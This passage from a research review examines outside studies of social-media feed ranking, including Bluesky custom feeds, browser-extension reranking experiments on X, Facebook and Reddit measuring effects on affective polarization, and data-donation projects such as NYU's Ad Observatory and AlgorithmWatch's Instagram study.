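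The researchers also checked the labels, and agreed with the labeller on 83.7% of a sample of 1,000 labelled posts. They then read 1,000 random posts from the firehose and judged 4.5 times as many to be harmful as the labeller had marked, so by their standard it caught only about 22% of harmful posts. Other readers might judge harm differently, but they could repeat the check. Outsiders can't do this on Facebook because they can't get a random sample of all posts, which they would need to find what moderators missed.

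The firehose also lets researchers compare what a feed showed with nearly everything it could have shown. But Bluesky does not publish how its labeller reaches decisions, so Singh and colleagues had to infer the role of automation from delays. Researchers also can't tell from public data which posts a person saw.

A researcher who runs a feed can record what it sends to each user. Greenwood and Garg found that users of the Paper Skygest feed were four times as likely to like the post at the top as one that never rose above fifth place. The feed puts the newest posts first, so some of that difference could come from how new the posts were rather than from their position. Chan and colleagues' Reddit experiment avoided this problem.

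Greenwood and Garg suggest running randomized experiments in feeds like their Paper Skygest. Researchers could give different users different rankings without asking Bluesky's permission, and could promote posts from anywhere on the network. They would need to treat their users fairly, because the operator can see from each request who is reading and when. Paper Skygest shows users an explanation of the research during their first five visits and lets them opt out of the research without losing the feed.

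### Choosing values on X

X has nothing like a feed generator, so researchers who want to let its users choose a ranking have to rerank posts in the browser. For *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built an extension that lets users choose from 78 values. They started with 145 values from six published lists, some about life in general and some about social media. They dropped values that nobody could identify in a single post, such as "diversity of content", and merged those that tended to appear in the same posts. The final library includes "Wisdom", "Equality", "Adding humor" and "Spam, Reposts, Bots".

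Users move sliders to weight values from −1 to 1. The extension scrolls through the "For You" feed in the background and collects about 70 posts. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, rates how strongly each post expresses each chosen value, from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). The extension then sorts the posts by the weighted sum of their ratings. The whole process takes five to ten seconds.

Suppose a user gives humour a weight of 1 and spam a weight of −0.5. A very funny post that looks slightly like spam scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and a mildly funny post with no sign of spam scores 1. A friend's announcement that she is moving house probably scores 0 and ranks below both, even if the user would want to see it. The formula doesn't use X's engagement scores, but X has already used them to select the 70 posts.

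In a test on 12 of the values, the model agreed with human annotators 81% of the time about whether a value was present. On average, its ratings were closer to the group's view than a single annotator's were, so the mismatch is partly due to people disagreeing about what a post expresses.

Kolluri and colleagues first interviewed 12 people who tried one of the six lists and then the full library. Ten preferred the library, but all 12 tried it second, after some practice with the extension. In a larger experiment, 257 X users received either the full library or a single list and spent ten minutes adjusting their feeds. Users whose single list included "Equality" gave it an average weight of 0.50. Users with the full library gave it an average of 0.07 and gave more weight to related values such as compassion and broadmindedness.

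The researchers conclude that a bigger library of values lets people express their wishes more precisely. That is plausible, but users with the full library adjusted about 38 of the 78 values on average, and few people could think carefully about that many in ten minutes.

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tested whether people can recognize a chosen value in a feed ranked by it. They used 19 values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which places conflicting values, such as achievement and caring, on opposite sides of a circle. The 141 participants, all X users in the United States, completed a questionnaire about their own values. For each trial, an extension collected about 270 posts from a participant's "For You" feed.

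The participant then saw two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts side by side. One kept X's order, and the other put first the posts that most strongly expressed a value important to that person. Participants correctly identified which feed had more content reflecting the named value 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was about 90% for caring, but only 62% for freedom of action and 47% for avoiding upsetting others.

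In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider later recognized their own feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. A person who sets a dozen sliders might therefore not notice if the software ignored half of them, which is a problem for any middleware company that asks users to judge its honesty by looking at their feeds.

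Someone can also correctly identify the feed with more "tradition" in it and still prefer X's version. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found almost no correlation between X's order and the order people created with the sliders, and concluded that current ranking systems do not reflect the values users want to see. The result does not support so strong a conclusion, because X had already selected all the posts, and sorting them by anything unrelated to engagement, even their length, would also give a correlation near zero.

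### How much people want a choice

The two studies on X show that people can use value controls when researchers pay them to try. Each study lasted only one session, so they cannot show whether anyone would keep using the controls after the novelty wore off, or accept a ten-second wait every time.

Bluesky provides better evidence about lasting demand, because its users choose custom feeds without being paid. Roughly half of Paper Skygest's users stopped using it after the first week. Among the rest, use after 16 weeks was only slightly below its level in the second week, and about 810 people a week opened the feed on at least five days. A specialized feed can clearly be very valuable to a small group. There is much less evidence that most people want to choose a ranking system, which weakens Singh's case for banning platforms from offering one.

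Facebook's users might behave differently. Many people joined Bluesky because they disliked another platform, so they may be unusually interested in alternatives. But people unhappy with Facebook's ranking might have more reason to switch than people fairly content with Bluesky's. Few people use Bluesky's custom feeds partly because Bluesky advertises them badly, and a company forced by law to allow competing feeds could easily make them even harder to find.

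The costs would differ too. The For You feed can run on a gaming PC because Bluesky supplies a free stream of public posts and turns a list of identifiers into a finished feed. A developer on a platform that refuses access gets neither the stream nor this processing.

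## Two field experiments that reranked feeds without the platforms' help

Bluesky lets outsiders supply a ranking system, but Facebook, X and Reddit don't. During the 2024 US presidential election campaign, two teams of researchers got around this by reordering volunteers' feeds inside the browser. Both teams tested whether ranking affects affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. The researchers assigned each volunteer a ranking at random, rather than letting them choose one as Bluesky users do, so that the groups would be alike on average and any later difference between them would probably come from the ranking.

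### Intercepting a feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, describe the method and provide code for other researchers. In their own experiment on X, it worked like this:

1. A participant opens the "For You" feed in Chrome or Edge, and X's server responds with a batch of about 35 posts, five of which are advertisements.
2. The extension has already replaced the function that X's page uses to fetch data. Its own version holds the batch back before the page can display it.
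3. The extension sends the batch to the researchers' server, which extracts the text of each post, along with any post it quotes and the preview of any article it links to.
4. A small language model picks out the political posts in about half a second, and a larger one, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, scores them.
5. The server changes the order of the posts and returns the batch in X's own format, and the page displays it as usual.

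Participants saw X's usual loading circle until the new order was ready. This took about three seconds on average, but they waited only when they first opened the feed, because X loads later batches in the background while people scroll. Of 1,256 participants, 24 mentioned the delay afterwards. The control group's posts were also sent to the server and returned in X's order, so both groups waited equally long. Otherwise, the researchers could not have separated the effect of the new ranking from the effect of the delay.

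Moving a post down is fairly easy because the server can hold it and put it back once the participant has scrolled far enough. Moving a certain kind of post up is harder, because X may not have sent any. The researchers can then insert posts from elsewhere, such as other participants' feeds or a list of public accounts. Both teams did this for some of their participants, which made them less dependent on the platforms' choice of candidate posts.

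### A week with less hostility on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hostile political posts make people dislike the other party. *Science* published the study in 2025.

The researchers gave GPT-3.5 definitions of eight attitudes that earlier work had identified as harmful to democracy: dislike of the other party's supporters, support for undemocratic practices, support for undemocratic candidates, support for partisan violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of people in general, unwillingness to mix with the other side, and rejection of facts that favour the other side. A post that expressed at least four of these counted as hostile (the researchers' term is "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity"). About a third of the political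 posts in participants' feeds, or roughly a tenth of all posts, met this standard.

Participants were American adults who identified as Democrats or Republicans and used X on a computer. The researchers turned away people whose feeds were less than 5% political, about a quarter of those they screened. They recruited in July and August 2024, and 1,256 people completed the study. The researchers left everyone's feed unchanged for the first three days, then altered the treatment group's feeds for the next seven.

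There were really two experiments, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 people, the server pushed hostile posts down by a number of places that depended on their position and score:

places moved = position × score × 10

A post in third place that expressed five of the eight attitudes would move down 3 × 5 × 10 = 150 places. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, and half viewed 94 or fewer, so not many would have scrolled far enough to see it. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% compared with the control group, so in practice the reranking came close to removing them.

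In the second experiment, with 529 people, the server inserted hostile posts that X had recently recommended to other participants from the same party. It added about 11 a day, which raised exposure by 23%.

Participants rated their feelings toward the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The day after the experiment, those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The 95% confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice as large.

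Opposite changes to the feed moved feelings in opposite directions, which is reassuring. But the two effects were similar in size, which is puzzling because the first experiment pushed down about 85 hostile posts a day and the second added only 11. The inserted posts may have been stronger, since the server drew them from the 100 highest-scoring posts available. The estimates may also be too imprecise to compare.

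In short surveys inside the feed, anger also fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale and sadness by about 4 when hostile posts were moved down. Both rose by similar amounts when the server added hostile posts. These changes had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers found no significant difference in time on X, visits, likes or reposts, though they accept that a larger study might find one.

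Piccardi and colleagues equate each change in warmth with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. They did not survey people again later, so no one knows whether the effects last as this comparison implies. Their warmth measure also covers only feelings toward the other party, which is strictly half of affective polarization.

### Five rankers on three platforms

Jonathan Stray, who contributed to the revised account of middleware, led a much larger experiment. His team invited researchers to submit ranking systems, which a panel of judges evaluated. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report on three systems from the competition and two that the team chose itself. Most of these rankers were designed to give people more of something good, whereas Piccardi's team had focused on reducing harmful posts.

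The team's own two rankers used classifiers from Jigsaw, a part of Google that makes software for judging online comments. "Uprank Bridging" moved up posts and comments that showed reasoning, personal experience, shared interests, compassion, respect or curiosity. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also penalized divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and toxic language, such as insults and threats:

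score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

A thoughtful but angry post with scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 would get 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2 and rank below a bland post with scores of 0.3, 0 and 0. "Uprank Bridging" alone would put the angry post first. Neither ranker added or removed anything, but each moved posts an average of about 30% of the batch's length, or 15 places in a batch of 50.

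The competition's three winners inserted new posts:

- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that didn't fit people's image of a party, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
- "Diverse Approval" replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. The team did not systematically check these predictions.
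- "Add News" inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political leanings, matched to topics already in the user's feed. These made up no more than 15% of the posts a user saw in a day.

More than 255,000 people started the screening questions, and 17,095 installed the extension. The team analysed the 9,386 who completed a first survey and kept the extension for at least a week. Random assignment put about two-sevenths of them in the control group and about one-seventh in the group for each ranker. A second survey, in the week before the election, drew 5,700 responses, and a third, in January 2025, drew 3,739.

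Across all five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people's scores differ. The index combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points, from an average of about 40.

The table gives the results for each ranker. The first two columns of numbers are in standard deviations, and the last three are in minutes a day. Asterisks mark results statistically significant at the 5% level.

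| Ranker | Polarization | User experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
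| All five, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

Most other outcomes did not change significantly, including well-being, empathy with the other party, knowledge of the news, support for partisan violence, and beliefs about how much violence the other side would support. Participants' trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. "Add News" was mainly meant to increase knowledge, but it did not make people any better at telling true headlines from false ones. It appeared to reduce polarization, though nobody knows why.

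The user-experience index was based on questions about whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, had a bad experience or seen something bad for the world. The decline came mainly from two rankers, "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes". Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that people may dislike having their assumptions contradicted. Both rankers also filled space in the feed with posts from accounts the user had never followed.

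### Did the platforms lose anything?

Stray and colleagues conclude, mainly from an increase in time spent on X, that a platform can reduce polarization without necessarily hurting its business. The results for individual rankers make this conclusion less convincing. Only two of the five significantly increased time on X, and "Diverse Approval" reduced it by half a minute a day. Four of the five reduced time on Facebook, three of them significantly.

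The combined figures for time also seem to describe only the two Jigsaw rankers, since they almost match the figures Stray and colleagues give for those two alone. A likely reason is that their statistical model compares people who started on the same date, and the team based the control group's start date on the Jigsaw rankers, which began a month before the others. A simple average of all five rankers gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The gain on X is then less than half the published one.

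Participants spent little time on these sites in the browser, averaging about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. The published changes, each a fraction of a minute, therefore amount to 7% less time on Facebook, 11% more on X and 11% less on Reddit. Changes of this size would matter to a company that sells advertising. The figures are incomplete, because the extension could not measure time on phones, and some of the extra time on X might have come from people switching devices.

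### Testing the polarization result

A change of 0.027 standard deviations is very small, and the evidence for it is not strong. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.051. Stray and colleagues had named ten main outcomes in advance, and the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely they are to get a significant result by chance. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% threshold by ten. The polarization result does not meet that threshold, though the decline in user experience does. The 1.5-point change on the thermometer is not significant even at 5%.

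The effect may also depend on participants' use of X. When the team left out everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the experiment, the estimate fell to 0.015 and was no longer significant. When they left out only those who had used X for more than five minutes a week, it stayed at 0.027. The numbers are too small for either check to be conclusive.

Combining the rankers was reasonable, and the team committed to it before seeing the results. All five estimates point toward less polarization, which is mildly encouraging. But the combined figure shows only whether rankers designed by informed researchers reduce polarization on average, so a platform can't use it to choose among them. The estimates for individual rankers are too imprecise to show that "Add News" did better than "Diverse Approval", even though only one of them is statistically significant.

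More than two in five people who installed the extension removed it within a week. These people were the largest group of dropouts, but losing them probably did little damage to the comparison. Everyone's feed stayed in its usual order for at least the first two weeks, so a new ranking could not have driven them away. Their departure does limit the result to people willing to keep a researcher's software on their computer.

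Later dropouts are more worrying. About 53% of participants answered at least one follow-up survey, and only about 40% answered the last one. Response rates were almost identical in the treatment and control groups, and the team found no sign that reranking had put off particular kinds of people, based on traits such as education, party and initial polarization. That makes a serious bias less likely, though people could still differ in ways the surveys didn't measure.

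The experiment ran for about six months, but by the last survey in mid-January, the longest treatment had lasted only a little over four. The Jigsaw rankers started in early September, and the other three started in early October on X and Reddit and on 21 October on Facebook. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months, and suggest that they measured lasting effects. This may be true of the January answers, but the published estimate also includes answers from just before the election, when some people had been seeing a reranked Facebook feed for only a week or two.

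The participants were also unrepresentative of Americans. About 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and all of them did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. Piccardi's sample was also about two-thirds Democratic, but he and his colleagues found that responses did not differ significantly by party.

Neither experiment could show what would happen if a platform changed everybody's feed. Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be larger because the change would also reach phones, less polarized users would share fewer polarizing posts, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructively. The argument is plausible, but the incentive to write constructively could weaken if people learned to write hostile posts that the classifier scores as compassionate. Testing this would require either a platform's involvement or an experiment that reranks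 feeds for whole groups of connected users together.

The case for continuing this research is scale, since a platform can rerank everybody's feed every day. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other attempts to reduce polarization shifted thermometer ratings by an average of 5.4 points, much more than either experiment did. But most of those attempts were one-off sessions whose effects may not have lasted, and they would be hard to offer to a whole country.

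### Depending on Jigsaw

Jigsaw, a Google unit, supplied the classifiers for two of the five rankers and helped fund the experiment, and two of its employees were co-authors. Google doesn't own Facebook, X or Reddit, so it had less at stake in the results than those platforms would have, but it did have an interest in showing that its classifiers worked. Only one of the two Jigsaw rankers significantly reduced polarization, so the results don't clearly favor Jigsaw.

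The bigger problem is that other researchers will soon be unable to repeat this part of the experiment. The classifiers came from Perspective API, which will close at the end of December 2026 and accepted requests from new users only until February, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Some of the data behind the classifiers is public, so researchers could train a substitute. But "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also used private Jigsaw classifiers, so nobody outside the company can rebuild its ranking system exactly.

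Piccardi's experiment had a similar weakness because it relied on a commercial model from OpenAI. Researchers who work independently of the platform that owns the feed often have to depend on another technology company.

### Why phones are out of reach

Most social media use happens on phones, where neither extension worked. Piccardi and colleagues told their participants to use X only on a computer. Stray and colleagues let participants keep using their phones, where they could still see the platform's own feed, which probably weakened the effect of the reranking.

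Piccardi and colleagues explain why an extension can't simply move to a phone. Changing a platform's official app may break its terms of service. Many apps also accept data only over a connection they can verify as the platform's own, which stops other software from intercepting posts. App stores don't allow unauthorized versions of the major apps.

Researchers could instead build an app that opens the platform's mobile website and runs the extension's code inside it. Android users can usually install such an app from outside the official store, but Apple is much stricter and might reject it. Even if Apple approved it, participants would have to give up their usual app for months, and people willing to do that might be even less typical than those willing to install an extension.

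An easier option is to estimate how much of the treatment people missed by comparing the posts each participant liked through the extension with all the posts they liked publicly. Someone with 10 likes in the browser and 90 elsewhere received much less of the new ranking than someone with 90 in the browser and 10 elsewhere. This works only on platforms where likes are public.

### Earlier studies that found no change

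Before these two experiments, the best evidence suggested that changing a feed did not affect polarization. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on experiments with Facebook and Instagram users. They replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts and political ads, and showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources. According to Stray and colleagues, none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization. The chronological feed changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but it did not change their political attitudes.

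Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer an explanation based on the seven-week experiment on X described earlier. In that experiment, turning the ranked feed on changed people's political views, but turning it off did not. Only about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Those who switched from it to the ranked feed also became more likely to follow conservative activists, while people who turned the ranking off kept following the same accounts.

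The researchers think the followed accounts explain the difference. A ranked feed introduces people to accounts they choose to follow, and posts from those accounts keep appearing after they switch to a chronological feed. Meta's participants had been using ranked feeds before the experiments began, so turning the ranking off may have come too late to undo its effect. This is a good explanation, though people who had chosen a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways that made them easier to persuade.

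But it doesn't explain the results on polarization. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in their measure of partisanship and affective polarization in either direction, even when people switched the ranking on for the first time. They suggest that feelings about parties are more rigid than opinions about current events.

The type of change probably matters too. Switching to a chronological feed removes some hostile posts and adds others, and also changes much that has nothing to do with hostility. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the posts they thought were harmful and left the rest alone. If hostile posts make people colder toward the other party, their approach is much more likely to show it.

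The results also conflict less than they seem to. Gauthier and colleagues' figures imply margins of error of roughly 0.03 standard deviations, about the size of the effect in Stray's experiment, so a study like theirs could easily miss a change that small. All these studies are consistent with the conclusion that turning off a platform's ranking does little to reduce polarization and that targeting particular kinds of posts may do slightly more.

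### What a platform's cooperation adds and costs

A cooperating platform could remove most of the technical limits on these experiments. It could change feeds in the phone app, choose from all the candidate posts, and assign connected groups of users to the same ranking to measure how people influence one another. It would also have an exact record of what each participant had seen.

About 85% of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment said they had mostly stayed on the assigned feed, but the researchers could check only the few hundred who agreed to run a browser extension. Among those, 89% were on the assigned feed. The researchers also say their sample was too small to reliably compare the effects on different kinds of people.

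Working independently is also expensive. Stray's team spent more than $400,000 on recruitment, over 80% of it on finding people rather than paying them for surveys. They needed so many people so quickly that for a few weeks they nearly exhausted the supply of participants available through the American market-research industry. A platform could enrol the same number from its existing users at almost no cost. Many participants were also confused about when they would be paid, which may be why so many removed the extension.

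In return, independent researchers can choose their own questions and, as Piccardi and colleagues point out, test changes that a platform would never try for business reasons. X, for example, would be unlikely to agree to an experiment that might show its feed makes people hate each other. A platform that partners with researchers can also refuse a design or limit the data it shares, and outsiders have few ways to check its work.

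A platform can still affect an independent experiment. The company can change its ranking system partway through without telling anyone, change its data format in a way that breaks the extension, or threaten the developer with legal action.

### Consent

Both teams obtained approval from a university ethics board and got participants' consent before collecting data from their feeds. Piccardi and colleagues recommend telling people what an extension does and does not collect, letting them leave without penalty, and switching the extension off when the study ends. These precautions matter because the extension stays in the browser and can read the feed every day.

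Informed consent is harder to get when a study could change people's political feelings, because participants who know exactly what researchers expect may give the answers they think the researchers want. Stray's team told people that it was studying the effects of social media, hoped to improve their experience, and would make "small changes to which content you see". This understated the change, which replaced a fifth of each person's feed, and participants reported a slightly worse experience.

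Piccardi's second experiment raises a more serious concern, because it deliberately showed people more hostile posts during an election campaign. The researchers argue that this added no risk, since the posts were already on X and X reranks feeds anyway. That argument is hard to reconcile with their finding that the posts made people angrier, sadder and colder toward the other party. A better defence is that participants had consented, the treatment lasted a week, the changes were small, and the result gave much stronger evidence that hostile posts cause the effect.

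Participants in a reranking experiment can't consent for the other people who see their likes and replies on the real platform. In *Outer Limits*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) contrast this with experiments contained inside the browser. Their extension shows invented posts on real Reddit pages and intercepts votes and comments before they reach Reddit. Mao and colleagues cite the moderators of the r/ChangeMyView community, who reported that researchers had posted AI-generated comments there without telling anyone. Reranking is much less intrusive than that because the researchers publish nothing. Mao and colleagues' method avoids affecting other users at all, but it can't show how people behave in their own feeds.

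The people who wrote the posts had no say either. Stray's team recorded 196 million items that participants saw, which raises Keller's objection about the cousin's photographs, except that here a university has the data instead of a middleware company. An ethics board can require secure storage, but the cousin still doesn't know that researchers have a copy. Researchers could keep the posts on the participant's computer by running a small model in the browser, but both teams used models that ran on servers.

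## The NYU Ad Observatory and other data-donation projects

To study what a platform shows people, researchers need records from many users' screens. Platforms rarely supply these, so researchers ask users to donate them. Data donation seems less intrusive than the reranking experiments in the previous section, but it has led to some of the most bitter disputes between platforms and outside researchers.

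### Two ways to donate

Some volunteers install an extension or app that records what a platform shows them from then on. A few tools would offer the user something in return. For example, Unfollow Everything 2.0 is a planned extension that would empty a user's Facebook feed and include an optional data-donation feature.

Other volunteers request a copy of the records a platform already holds and pass it on. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to this copy, normally within a month. A careful donation then works like this:

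1. The volunteer requests the file from the platform and downloads it.
2. The volunteer opens it in the researchers' software, which runs on the volunteer's own device.
3. The software picks out the fields the study needs, such as the dates and links of videos watched, and ignores the rest, such as private messages.
4. The volunteer looks through the result, deletes anything too personal, and sends it.

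Because the filtering happens on the volunteer's device, the researchers never receive the friends' messages. An exported file can also go back years and include what someone did on a phone, which a browser extension can't record. But it can omit the detail a researcher most needs. Google's export of a person's YouTube history lists which videos they watched and when, but not whether YouTube recommended each video or the person searched for it, which an extension can record.

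### What the Ad Observatory collected

In September 2020, Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and colleagues at New York University launched the Ad Observatory, a public website about political advertising on Facebook. Its data came from volunteers who installed a browser extension called Ad Observer. By late October, more than 6,500 volunteers had installed it, according to Fox Business' *Facebook seeks shutdown of NYU research into political ad targeting* (2020).

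Facebook's public archive of political ads, the Ad Library, already listed who paid for each one. But Cybersecurity for Democracy, the researchers' group, explains in its *Summary of findings* that political ads disappear from the archive if Facebook fails to identify them as political. Someone who has only the archive therefore can't tell what is missing. The volunteers could help because the missing ads had appeared on their screens.

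Ad Observer copied each ad along with Facebook's explanation of why the user was seeing it. Volunteers could add their age group, gender and ethnicity, but Ad Observer's privacy policy says that NYU did not collect their identities. People who left the project therefore could not withdraw the ads they had already donated, because NYU could not tell which ones were theirs.

The extension soon turned up ads that Facebook had missed. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Promised To Label Political Ads* (2020) reported less than two weeks before the presidential election that Mitú, a website for young Latinos, was running 11 ads for Joe Biden without the required disclosure of who had paid. The researchers also found ads without the disclosure from the Daily Wire, a right-wing site, and from Chinese state television. The donated explanations also revealed how advertisers chose their audiences. The project's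 page in the Firefox add-on store, by Cybersecurity for Democracy, mentions job ads that excluded women and Donald Trump's ads aimed at fans of Audi.

Volunteers are much better at proving that unlabelled ads exist than at measuring how common they are. Edelson's team had estimated that Facebook failed to label 9.7% of political and issue ads between May 2018 and June 2019, but that was before Ad Observer existed. Suppose Facebook has 200 million American users and the 6,500 volunteers are typical of them. The chance that at least one volunteer sees a particular ad is then:

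chance = 1 − (1 − 6,500 ÷ 200,000,000)^(number of people who see the ad)

An ad seen by 100,000 people would have a 96% chance of reaching a volunteer, compared with 28% for an ad seen by 10,000 people and 3% for one seen by 1,000. If there were thousands of narrowly targeted ads, the project would catch some but miss nearly all the others.

### Facebook's privacy argument

Clark (2021), a product management director at Facebook, says in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* that the company warned the researchers in the summer of 2020, before they launched the extension, that it would break Facebook's terms. Facebook sent a formal letter on 16 October and gave them 45 days to stop. On 3 August 2021 it disabled the accounts of Edelson, McCoy and a lead engineer on the project.

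Edelson had told Facebook only hours earlier that she and McCoy were studying disinformation on the platform around the 6 January attack on the US Capitol, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute (2021), whose lawyers represented them. The timing looks bad for Facebook, though the company had been objecting for a year.

Clark mainly complained that the extension gathered usernames, profile links and other data about people who had not agreed to take part. McCoy, quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, answered that these "users" were advertisers who had consented to making their ads public. Facebook had also suggested that the extension could expose people who liked or commented on an ad. Senators Klobuchar, Coons and Warner (2021) asked for evidence of this in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, because NYU and other researchers had confirmed that the extension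 collected nothing outside the frame of the ad.

Mozilla's *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* supports the researchers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension's code and consent screens before recommending it, and found that it collected no personal posts or information about friends. Mozilla was an ally of the project, but the code was public, so Facebook could have pointed to any part that collected more. The risk to bystanders appears to have been small.

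Clark also said that Facebook had offered the researchers a more comprehensive dataset on ad targeting in the 2020 election, and that they had declined it. According to the senators, press reports suggested that this dataset covered only the three months before the election and left out ads seen by fewer than 100 people. It may well have contained far more ads than the volunteers donated, but researchers could not use data selected by Facebook to find out which ads Facebook had failed to recognize as political.

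Finally, Clark wrote that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". The order came from a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, over claims that Facebook had misled users about privacy. The FTC added new requirements after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which cost Facebook $5 billion. Given that history, Facebook has good reason to be strict about outsiders who collect data.

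The FTC rejected the argument two days later. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine (2021), who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, told Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Levine also hoped that Facebook was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". According to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*, Facebook had by then conceded that the researchers had broken the privacy terms it wrote in response to the order, not the order itself. The letter removed one of Facebook's justifications, but it did not give the researchers a right to continue, and Levine added that the FTC does not settle individual disputes between Facebook and others.

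The extension kept working after Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, because it ran in the volunteers' browsers. Fortune (2021) reported that it was still sending data. But the researchers lost access to Facebook's archive of political ads, so they could no longer easily check which donated ads Facebook had labelled.

The group still published a much larger audit in December 2021 with colleagues at the Belgian university KU Leuven, using ads from Facebook's own library instead of donated ones. Michigan Public (2021) reports that the researchers analysed about 34 million ads from more than 215,000 advertisers. Among political ads that advertisers had not declared, Facebook missed 61% more than it caught, and 55% of the ads it flagged in the United States were not political. More than 70,000 political ads ran during Facebook's ban on them around the 2020 election.

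Ad Observer remained available, but its Firefox page later listed only 556 users. That figure excludes people using other browsers, but a group that small would see very few of the important ads.

### AlgorithmWatch and Instagram

Facebook made similar complaints about a project on Instagram, which it also owns. In March 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a European watchdog group, launched a browser add-on that collected volunteers' Instagram feeds. About 1,500 people installed it over 14 months.

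The project's best-known result, reported in Kayser-Bril's *Undress or fail*, came from an early group of 26 volunteers who followed some of 37 professional content creators, such as travel and fitness bloggers. The add-on opened Instagram at regular intervals and recorded which posts were at the top. The creators published 1,737 posts between February and May 2020, and image-recognition software found women in bikinis or underwear, or bare-chested men, in 21% of them. Such posts made up 30% of the creators' posts in the volunteers' feeds. Posts showing women in bikinis or underwear were 54% more likely to appear, and posts showing bare-chested men were 28% more likely. Posts with food or landscapes were about 60% less likely to appear.

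Comparing the volunteers' feeds with everything the creators published gives a rough idea of what Instagram could have shown, but it does not reveal why Instagram chose as it did. Facebook replied that it ranks posts by users' interests and not by "arbitrary factors like the presence of swimwear". That could be true even if the finding is correct, because a system that rewards popular posts will favour swimwear photos if people like them more, without needing to detect swimwear. Kayser-Bril cites a Facebook patent that mentions "state of undress" as a possible factor, but companies patent many things they never use. With only 26 volunteers, a few unusual feeds could also have strongly influenced the result.

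The German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung later used thousands of the project's data donations to study politics. AlgorithmWatch says the newspaper showed that far-right posts appeared higher in users' feeds.

AlgorithmWatch (2021) reports that Facebook told it in May 2021 that its add-on broke Facebook's ban on automated data collection. Facebook said it would move to "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the issue, which AlgorithmWatch took as a threat to sue. AlgorithmWatch closed the project on 13 July and deleted its data, saying that an organization of its size could not risk going to court against a trillion-dollar company. Facebook told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it had not threatened to sue and had looked for ways to let the project continue. Even if Facebook did not intend a threat, the effect was much the same, because a small group has to plan for a possible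 lawsuit when it receives such a message.

Facebook's privacy complaint was more substantial here than in the NYU case, because Instagram feeds are full of photographs by people who, like Keller's cousin, had not consented to the collection. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted such data on arrival, but under the GDPR, collecting and sending personal data already counts as processing it. That does not make the project illegal, since the law allows some processing without consent, but removing the data inside the browser would have been safer.

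*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (2022) collected data through a browser extension. According to the consent form, the extension would remove identifying information before any data left the browser and would uninstall itself when the study ended.

### RegretsReporter and YouTube's buttons

Mozilla recruited far more volunteers for its extension, RegretsReporter, which let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) covers July 2020 to May 2021. In that time, 37,380 people installed the extension, but only 1,662 of them (4.4%) used it to report videos, sending 3,362 reports in total.

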